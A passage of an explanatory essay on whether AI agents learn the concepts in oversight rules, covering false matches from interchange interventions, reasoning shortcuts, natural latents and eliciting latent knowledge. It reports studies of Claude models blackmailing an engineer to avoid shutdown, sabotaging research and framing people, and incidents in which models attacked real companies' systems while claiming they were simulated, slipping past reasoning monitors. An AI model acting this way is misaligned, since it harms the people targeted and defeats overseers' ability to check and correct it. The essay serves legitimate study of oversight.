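(The proof also needs the untouched network to give the algorithm's answers already, although the theorem doesn't list this as a condition. Otherwise, swapping an input with itself would reveal the mismatch. The network does give those answers in addition but not under the gender rule, so for the gender rule Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the map to change nothing when source and base had the same gender.)

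Rotations can't magnify a difference, so the conditions for parasites are stricter. The classes must already be far enough apart for their difference to push activations over the threshold, which means a must be greater than max + b. This makes parasites rarer with rotations, but not impossible. The numbers in the example don't meet this condition.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activations, applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of these. This was enough to make a subject's gender control the verb's number in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations worked about as well, raising the odds of the target verb form more than twelvefold at the best layer.

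Another experiment shows why generalisation can't establish that a match is genuine. Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the addition test, read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and labelled their sentiment. The map linked topic to label, so that swapping in a sentence about entertainment would make "positive" more likely and swapping in one about food would make "negative" more likely. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the target label over the other by about 37. The model distinguishes food from entertainment, and this carries over to new words, but the map supplies the false link from topic to sentiment each time.

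### The carry digit

Nobody would seriously propose that English verbs depend on gender, so that false match does no harm. A false match for the carry in addition could do harm, because researchers had good reason to expect to find a carry. Mueller and colleagues found that rotations locate it poorly in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. With the slightly more flexible map, swapping the carry worked well, changing the answer by 10 as it should.

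Sutter, Yao and colleagues examined the two coordinates more closely, though the result could easily have been reported as finally finding the carry. They moved prompts throughout this two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. All the unaltered prompts lay in a region where neither change occurred.

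They made the same kind of map for subject-verb agreement, a concept that Pythia does use. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. The same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output, as it should for a concept that the model uses.

Next, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The suspected carry therefore seems to matter slightly more than a random subspace, but far less than a variable that many of the sums depend on would. This isn't conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

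Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran a more persuasive test, in which they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. No sensible method of addition would do this, yet every map was at least 96.6% accurate. Being able to change the answer by 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model carries the one. Llama may still represent the carry in some non-linear way, but this match doesn't show that it does.

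These checks are harder to interpret for the concepts in a rule. The definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues have no general definition of causal independence. They suggest that independence is clear if the concepts are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. But an overseer looks for concepts that ought to affect the agent's actions. Room temperature and cooling are closely related in any storeroom, so the overseer couldn't tell from the concepts alone that this particular agent doesn't connect them.

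### Certifying a rule by a false match

Suppose the overseer of the three-neuron agent certifies the rule about room temperature because every swap worked. The certificate is then wrong on exactly the days the overseer wanted it for. When the room reaches 10 °C while the corridor stays at 6 °C, the agent sends the command for 6 °C and the goods spoil.

Monitoring the direction from the swap test would add to the confusion. On that day, n₁ + n₂ is 10, so the monitor correctly reports that the room is at 10 °C. The overseer would probably conclude that the agent had registered the heat and broken the rule anyway, and might penalize disobedience more heavily, even though the agent has been following the corridor all along.

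The overseer might also try to correct the agent through the same direction. Raising n₁ + n₂ increases the cooling, so the correction would appear to work, but it changes the command by the size of the adjustment and doesn't make the agent respond to the room's temperature. With the room at 10 °C and the corridor at 6 °C, setting the sum to 8 °C would lower the command from 6 to 4, although the overseer had asked for the response to a room at 8 °C.

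Deleting a concept can fail in the same way. If a hospital forbids an agent to use patients' gender, an engineer might locate "gender" by swaps, remove that subspace and certify that the agent complies. But if the subspace was a parasite, the agent could still use gender through the activations it used before, just as Llama could add almost as well without its supposed carry.

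## Agents that learn to satisfy a rule with the wrong concept

An engineer can build concepts into an agent rather than search for them in a trained network. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns the raw input into values for named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed logical program computes the action from those values. The action therefore depends on the variable called "red light" by design. But the training data usually label the right actions and not the concepts, so the network has to learn what each name stands for. It may learn a meaning that leads to the right actions but differs from the intended one, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

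### Two crates on a shelf

Suppose a storeroom agent must never put a frozen crate and a chilled crate on the same shelf. Its network maps a photograph of each crate to a bit, which should be 1 for frozen and 0 for chilled. The program rejects a pair if the two bits differ. During training, the overseer tells the agent only whether each pair is mixed.

If the agent reads every crate the same way, it has four possible readings: it can get both kinds right, swap them, call everything frozen, or call everything chilled. Training rules out the last two, because an agent that gives every crate the same bit never detects a mixed pair. The correct and swapped readings both pass every test, because 1 − a differs from 1 − b exactly when a differs from b, so no number of further pairs will separate them.

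Interchange interventions also would not distinguish the swapped agent from one that reads the crates correctly. If we replace an agent's bit for one crate with its bit for another, the verdict changes in the same way for both agents.

The swap does no harm as long as this is the only rule. But if the overseer adds "frozen crates go in the freezer", the agent will freeze the chilled goods and leave the frozen ones to thaw. One photograph labelled "frozen" during training would have prevented this.

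### Counting the readings that fit

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as any model could but doesn't match the true concepts. More training on the same data can't remove the shortcut because the fit can't be improved.

They also show how to count the readings that fit. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule, which turns a combination into an answer. A reading α fits if

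β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Suppose that the input reveals the true concepts, the concepts determine the answer, every combination of concepts occurs in training, and the network can learn any reading. If n combinations lead to the same answer, the network can report each of them as any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The product of these numbers over all the answers is the total number of readings that produce the right answers.

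With two crates, two combinations are mixed and two are not, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit. There are more than two because each bit can now depend on both photographs. The network could, for instance, label every unmixed pair as two frozen crates.

A common test in this field is to show a network two handwritten digits and tell it only their sum. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, and by the same formula, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways of reading them give the correct sums. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of neuro-symbolic system on this task until they had 30 models of each type that predicted the sums almost perfectly. Depending on the type, 83% to 100% of the models had learned a shortcut, even though the training data included every pair.

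When the researchers made the network read each digit separately and in the same way, no model learned a shortcut. Pairs of equal digits prevent shortcuts. For example, if the network reads 4 as some number k, then two 4s add up to 2k, which equals 8 only if k = 4.

The same result held on a task with three bits, where the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. All the models had shortcuts at first, and none did once they read each bit separately and in the same way. This works for three bits because swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns an odd number of 1s into an even one. It fails for two crates because the swap leaves the answer unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind in the rules.

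### When the rule changes

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network outputs "red light" whenever it sees either one, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still obeys the rule. But an ambulance may drive through red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, so an ambulance using the same network could hit pedestrians that the network labels as red lights.

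| Scene | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, no pedestrian | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light, no pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Green light, pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light, pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

The ambulance follows its new rule exactly and drives at people. An engineer could even give a valid proof that the program never lets it proceed when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be useless. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the car's explanations are wrong too, since it would report a red light as its reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian.

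The 2023 study also used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, where the number of readings that fit the rules has more than 900 digits. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false detections. The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all its concept values about equally often.

| What the training used | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
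|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions, concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Correct actions, concept labels, entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. An overseer who compared these systems only by how well they drive would therefore choose one with poor concepts. Shortcuts cause only part of the shortfall. Even a network trained only on concept labels scored about 60, so many of the errors are probably ordinary mistakes in recognising what is in the picture.

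### How far the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If someone labels every concept in every combination, only the intended reading fits, but this requires a lot of labeling. Another remedy is reconstruction, where the network must be able to rebuild the input from its concepts and a description of the style. It then can't assign the same concepts to two different situations.

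Marconato and colleagues' formulas show how much these remedies help in the two small examples. Every count includes the intended reading. The labelled combination is a chilled crate followed by a frozen one in the first example, and a pedestrian at a green light in the second.

| Remedy | Readings that fit: two crates | Readings that fit: pedestrian or red light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 27 |
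| Reconstruction | 4 | 6 |
| Labels for one combination | 8 | 9 |
| Reconstruction and those labels | 2 | 2 |
| Each reported concept depends only on its own true concept | 2 | 1 |

Reconstruction would rule out the car that never reports "pedestrian", because it gives the same report for three different scenes. But it would allow a car that swaps the two concepts, and an ambulance using that car's concepts would also drive at pedestrians when the light is green. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

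Recognizing each concept separately solves the driving example in theory. This is hard in practice because a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same image, whereas the two digits come in separate ones.

Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can be very effective at teaching the right ones. In one experiment, the network saw only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If it learns only from sums, it can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and still get every sum right. If it learns only from products, it can read 2 as anything, because 2 appears only with 0. But the false reading for sums gives 0 × 2 = 1, so only the true digits fit both tasks. The three types of system scored essentially zero on concepts when trained on sums, between 38 and 78 when trained on products, and at least 98 when trained on both.

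For the ambulance, this means training on the emergency rule from the start. If the network can already tell whether there is an emergency, the number of readings that fit both rules falls from 27 to four. All four identify pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they detect a red light when a pedestrian is present, and neither rule depends on that. But this approach requires the overseer to think of emergencies in advance.

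The remedies become less reliable when some combinations are missing from the training data. In another experiment, the network saw only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Even if the network reads each digit separately and in the same way, 36 ways of reading the digits fit the training data. One of them reads 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, which still add up to 12. (Marconato and colleagues give 7 × 7 = 49 readings, but solving their equations gives six possibilities for the even digits and six for the odd ones.)

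Correct labels for the digits 4 and 9 rule out every reading except the intended one. The table gives the concept scores when the researchers added these labels and other remedies.

| What the training used | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sums, reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sums, labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Sums, labels, reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
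| Sums, labels, entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All of these | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

When trained on sums alone, the three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but got almost every digit wrong. Labels alone helped much less than we would expect from the number of readings that fit. That number applies to perfectly trained models, and real training can get stuck before it produces one. The version of Semantic Loss in this experiment also computes the sum with an extra neural layer instead of strict arithmetic, so it has more freedom to use odd concepts. An overseer who has proved that only one reading fits therefore still has to check that the agent learned it.

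Concept labels can also be wrong. In the driving data, annotators marked many concepts needed for turning left as absent when they were present, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict that they were absent.

Two years later, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues still say that finding effective remedies that don't need many labels is an open problem. They also argue that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture can't solve it, because the shortcuts come largely from the rules and the data.

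### Language models and the words of a rule

A language model learns what "pedestrian" means from traffic reports, novels and court judgments, so it doesn't have to infer the meaning from a record of when cars stopped. A model that confused pedestrians with red lights would have predicted most of these texts badly. Training on such varied text resembles training on a huge number of tasks that share the same concepts, so the model seems unlikely to swap two familiar concepts completely. But a model that understands a rule's words can still learn something narrower than the rule from examples of how to follow it.

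Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They placed Claude models in fictional situations where a model could pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. They then tried to reduce the misbehaviour with different training data. The table gives average misbehaviour rates for Claude Sonnet 4 over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads.

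| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The small effect of the plain examples is surprising, since the AI resisted a very similar temptation in all of them. The effect may have been small because these examples, like the record of when the car stopped, fit more than one rule. They fit both "do not harm people to reach your goal" and "do not give in to the temptation in a story like this one". An answer that discusses why blackmail is wrong works a little like a concept label, because it identifies the consideration that should decide the case.

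That is only an analogy, and the experiments measured what the models did, not which concepts their actions depended on. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their findings. But the quality of the answers clearly matters. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrites its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

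A low score on the original tests was also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in those tests but not in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did best in the audits too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. Training directly on the test can leave an overseer worse off if it hides a problem without solving it.

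Good behaviour also depended on details that no rule mentions. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, models fall back on what they learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Most of that safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made the models improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use there.

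Some training that looked nothing like the tests still improved behaviour on them. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also summarises a 2026 study in which teaching models the content of such a document improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

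It is hard to say how typical these successes are. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against a failure can therefore have broad effects, at least when the failure is easy to measure and researchers can try many methods.

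### Wrong concept, wrong belief or disregard

Even when a model has learned the intended rule, it can misjudge whether the rule applies. Suppose an agent must not open a crate without the manager's permission but opens one anyway. At least three explanations are possible, and each suggests a different change that would have stopped the agent.

| What went wrong | Example | What would have stopped the agent |
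|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept | It counts any unlocked crate as permitted | Locking the crate |
| Wrong belief | It thinks the manager has agreed | Clear evidence that the manager has not |
| Disregard | It knows the manager has not agreed | Neither of these, if it can get past a lock |

Anthropic made changes of this kind when it reviewed the cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models acted against real companies' systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems the models were allowed to target. The researchers restarted the models from points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence, and observed whether they continued.

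Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's system and the name matched the fictional target's. The model seems to have had roughly the right concept of authorisation but a careless belief about the facts, because it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. If its concept had been that anything within reach is permitted, those clues should have made little difference.

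An unreleased research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. When the model later realised its mistake, it immediately stopped its attack. In most reruns, however, it continued, so the wrong belief may not fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been luck.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is closer to disregard than the other cases, although a model that needed near certainty before accepting that something was real would behave the same way. The belief also seems to have depended on the task. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the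 preceding record, they were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

These cases show how hard it is to tell a wrong belief from disregard by reading a model's explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' belief that their targets were simulated, because that was what the models had written, but it withdrew this explanation in September. One type of automated monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have made the same mistake. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

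Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

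## When two world models must share a concept

Labels, swaps and extra training tasks all require work on one particular agent. An overseer could skip some of this work if any model good enough to predict the world had to contain certain concepts. Good predictions alone don't ensure this. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out which concepts must still carry over from one model to the other.

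### Two conditions

Suppose Alice, an overseer, and Bob, an agent, each have a model of the same observations, which we divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable (one that nobody observes directly), L for Alice and M for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They also assume that each latent satisfies mediation, which means that once we know its value, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.

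They then give the condition under which L must be a function of M, whatever latent Bob uses. L must also satisfy redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines L, and so does X₂ alone. They call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated regions, after the gas has settled. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, so redundancy holds. Once we know the temperature, the details of one region reveal practically nothing about the other, because the chaotic motion of the molecules destroys any other connection, so mediation holds too. The speed of a single molecule would fail redundancy, because the other region doesn't reveal it. "Above or below 20 °C" would fail mediation,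 because even if we knew the gas was above 20 °C, a reading of 35 °C in one region would still help us predict the other.

The first half of the proof shows that M determines L. Suppose that L satisfies redundancy but M leaves open whether L is 1 or 2. Since X₁ and X₂ each determine L, learning X₁ would settle L and so reveal something new about X₂. This contradicts the assumption that M accounts for everything X₁ reveals about X₂.

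The redundancy condition is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it about X₂. If L has to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two sets of observations, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob can translate between them in both directions.

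### How much error to expect

Real observations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about a variable, where a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Let ε_med be the error in mediation for M, and ε_red the most uncertainty about L that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. Then

remaining entropy of L, given M ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

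In their example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let L be the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails was more common, and let M be the coin's bias. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is therefore uncertain about the median by at most about 0.12 bits. (Because only one of the two redundancy conditions is inexact here, a more careful calculation halves this.)

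An error of 0.12 bits means that the best guess of the median is wrong at most 6% of the time, and the actual figure is about 1.3%. But nearly all the wrong guesses occur when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which is where a rule about "more heads than tails" would have its threshold. An agent that gains by staying close to the threshold would encounter these cases far more often than Carol does.

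Entropy is also a poor measure of whether a model includes rare dangers. A fire that breaks out on one day in 10,000 has an entropy of only 0.0015 bits. A model could therefore meet the 0.12-bit bound with no information about fires.

### Natural latents in the storeroom

Which concepts are natural latents depends on which observations the two models have to explain. The table gives four cases for the storeroom, assuming perfect thermometers.

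| X₁ | X₂ | Coolers | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures of zones 1 and 2 | Temperatures of zones 3 and 4 | Always even | The common temperature |
| Temperatures of zones 1 and 2 | Temperatures of zones 3 and 4 | Each set independently | None, except a constant |
| All four temperatures | Share of goods spoiled | Each set independently | W, the share of zones above 8 °C |
| All four temperatures | Which zones have spoiled goods | Each set independently | Which zones are above 8 °C |

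In the second case, the zones have nothing in common for a latent to explain, so Bob can use a constant as his latent, and the mean temperature H is not a function of a constant. In the third case, both the temperatures and the spoilage determine W, and once we know W, the temperatures carry no further information about how much has spoiled. Any latent that explains the connection between them must therefore determine W, which is the same variable that made the overseer's rule safe.

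This guarantee assumes that the two models already agree about uneven temperatures, which records of even cooling can't ensure.

The theorem also covers prediction but not intervention. When only the weather varies, a latent for the room's temperature and one for the corridor's can each be computed from the other, as the theorem requires. So an overseer who relied on the theorem could still end up with the agent that guards the corridor.

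The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the concept. In the second half of the proof, Bob's latent is just a copy of X₁. A model that stores half the raw readings "contains" the temperature in this sense, even if nothing in it computes a temperature. The overseer still needs the causal tests described earlier to find out whether the agent's commands depend on the concept.

Many words in rules may not refer to natural latents. "Permission" would be close to one if managers always recorded it both on a signed form and in a separate log, and the two records had nothing else in common. If managers sometimes give permission with a nod and withdraw it with a frown, the form alone won't determine whether permission was given. An overseer could bring the concept closer to meeting the conditions by requiring both records, but the natural latent would then be whatever the two records have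 in common, including any permission forged in both.

Two extensions make the theory easier to apply. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching data for three variables where knowing any one makes the other two independent. Its theorem is that if a looser, stochastic latent exists, so does one that the observations determine. The original proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

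The second extension covers models with many parts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat in which each latent belongs to the set of observations it influences. In one example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good model has one latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape that all clusters share. If two models are perfect by the theory's standard, each latent in one is a function of the matching latent in the other and the broader latents above it. This requires that all the latents influencing a point can be worked out from that point alone, which is roughly true of a cluster's position. Concepts such as "zone", "room" and "building" form a similar hierarchy, so this version may suit an overseer's vocabulary better than a single latent.

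### When an agent replaces its model

Alice and Bob could also be the same agent before and after it learns something. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the old goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

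De Blanc proposes to resolve the crisis by keeping the old goal and building a map from new states to old ones. If the map is uncertain, the value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would also avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may manipulate it.

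To choose the map, de Blanc compares two ways of predicting an action's effect. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the current state into the old model, predicts the result there, and translates it back with a second map. An algorithm adjusts both maps until the two predictions are as close as possible, for every action and in both directions, and until the models also match on the sensors. The comparison is much like the one that defines an exact abstraction, except that nobody has to specify the maps by hand.

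In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map found in ten runs and how that map carries over two goals.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third cell |
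|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map preserves the first goal, which is de Blanc's own, as we would hope. For the second goal, suppose an overseer had forbidden the agent to enter the old third cell. The agent clearly may not enter the new fourth cell, but the map doesn't settle whether it may enter the middle one. It gives the middle cell a probability of 0.503 of matching the old second cell and 0.496 of matching the old third. Mirroring the corridors swaps the old second and third cells and leaves the new middle cell in place, so the structure gives no reason to prefer either match. A rule that forbade any cell with a probability above one half of matching the old third cell would permit the middle cell because of what is probably a rounding error in the search.

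Even the first goal depends on what the overseer wanted. "At the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same cell in the old corridor but different cells in the new one. De Blanc mentions stopping one step short of the right end as a less plausible reading, but it would be the correct one if the overseer had wanted the agent to stay three steps from a heater on the left. The old goal didn't include the overseer's reason for choosing that cell, so no map between the models can recover it.

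De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the sensors and possible actions stay the same.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem offers some reassurance about the thermostat. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two regions of gas as the old one, and accounts for how the regions are connected, something in it must determine the temperature. But an agent usually changes its model because the old one made wrong predictions. In the corridor, the two models give different predictions about whether it takes three steps or four to cross. Their predictions may still match for other observations, but the theorem then applies only to concepts that can be determined from those observations.

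### Translating, or predicting what people would say

Even if a translation from the agent's concepts to the overseer's exists, an agent that we train to answer questions may learn something else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show under each plan it considers, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans look good because they tamper with the camera. The system's model must reflect the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what a tampered camera would show.

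The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal state. People would provide the correct answers for situations simple enough for them to understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator converts the model's variables into human ones. For example, the model might record what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator locates the diamond in the model and reports which description applies. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

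The following table applies the distinction to a storeroom where the overseer watches a temperature display and a camera.

| Situation | True temperature | Display | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 6 °C | 6 °C | 6 °C | 6 °C |
| Ice pack on the sensor, visible on camera | 10 °C | 6 °C | "The display is wrong" | "The display is wrong" |
| Cold air on the sensor, out of view | 10 °C | 6 °C | "The display is wrong" | 6 °C |

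Training can use only the first two kinds of day, because on the third the overseer doesn't know the right answer. The two reporters therefore do equally well in training if the overseer never makes a mistake. If the overseer does make mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces them.

The reporter an agent learns may depend on which is simpler. The translator needs a full correspondence between two models of the world, which could be very complicated. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which an agent that works with people may already have. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. They don't claim that the simulator is the more likely outcome.

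In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They define a training strategy as a choice of training data, objective and algorithm, where the objective can depend only on what the developers observe. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its environment, and honest if it accurately reports its own beliefs. They prove that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. Any strategy that favours no robustly capable agent over another may produce one that simulates the evaluation instead of reporting its beliefs.

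The main example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so the developers can't check an answer about sunshine against the facts. More sensors would help with some questions but not all. In another example, a person and a drone receive the same laser measurements of the drone's surroundings, but only the drone can interpret them.

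The theorem rules out certainty that a strategy will produce an honest agent, but a strategy could still do so most of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine an agent's internal state as well as its behaviour. But an overseer who has only checked answers, however many, can't exclude the human simulator.

A language model's understanding of ordinary words doesn't remove the problem. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) argues, using the example of "tree", that a model that predicts what people write benefits more from learning how people decide that something is a tree, including which fakes deceive them, than from learning what really is a tree. Asking the model for "an actual tree" doesn't help unless we know what it takes "actual" to mean. One reader replied that a model trained by live feedback from someone who wants real trees cut down would have to connect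 the word to the world. The response was that a papier-mâché copy could still fool that person.

Natural latents help explain this disagreement. The variable that connects two people's verdicts on the same object is whether it looks like a tree, while the variable that connects its wood and its leaves is closer to what a botanist means by "tree". Representing both variables helps a model that has to predict both kinds of observation, but it is then unclear which one the word "tree" in a rule activates.

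### Do capable learners converge on human concepts?

Some researchers expect most human concepts to be ones that any capable learner would find useful, a view known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect many learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two sets of observations, so a system with limited capacity saves space by using it. It is also the largest variable that can be read from either set alone, which helps a system cope with missing or faulty inputs. They add that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word.

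Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, has described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, sees this view as the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He argues that if human concepts can't be faithfully translated into an AI system's own, the system can't reliably follow instructions or do what people mean, and inspecting its internal state will reveal only loose correlations. A system that cared about "humans" might care about something we wouldn't recognise as human. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

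Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping than the quotation. He wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI system, because electrons are part of the environment that everyone has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", since a system with nothing like human effort might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. He considers human values heavily reflective, and Wentworth agrees that many are, since people care about their own feelings and about controlling their own futures. Yudkowsky also suspects that they disagree more about whether training can reliably direct a system towards any chosen goal, even one it can represent.

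Another commenter objects that a system which predicts people well must somehow represent their values, because those values affect what they do. This seems right, but as the commenter acknowledges, representing human values doesn't make a system share them. For rules, the first question is how reflective the words are. "Temperature" is hardly reflective. "Permission" depends on people's conventions rather than the agent's own workings, so an agent could learn it by observing people. "Harm" is harder to place, because it partly depends on what an experience is like for the person who has it.

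### Evidence from current models

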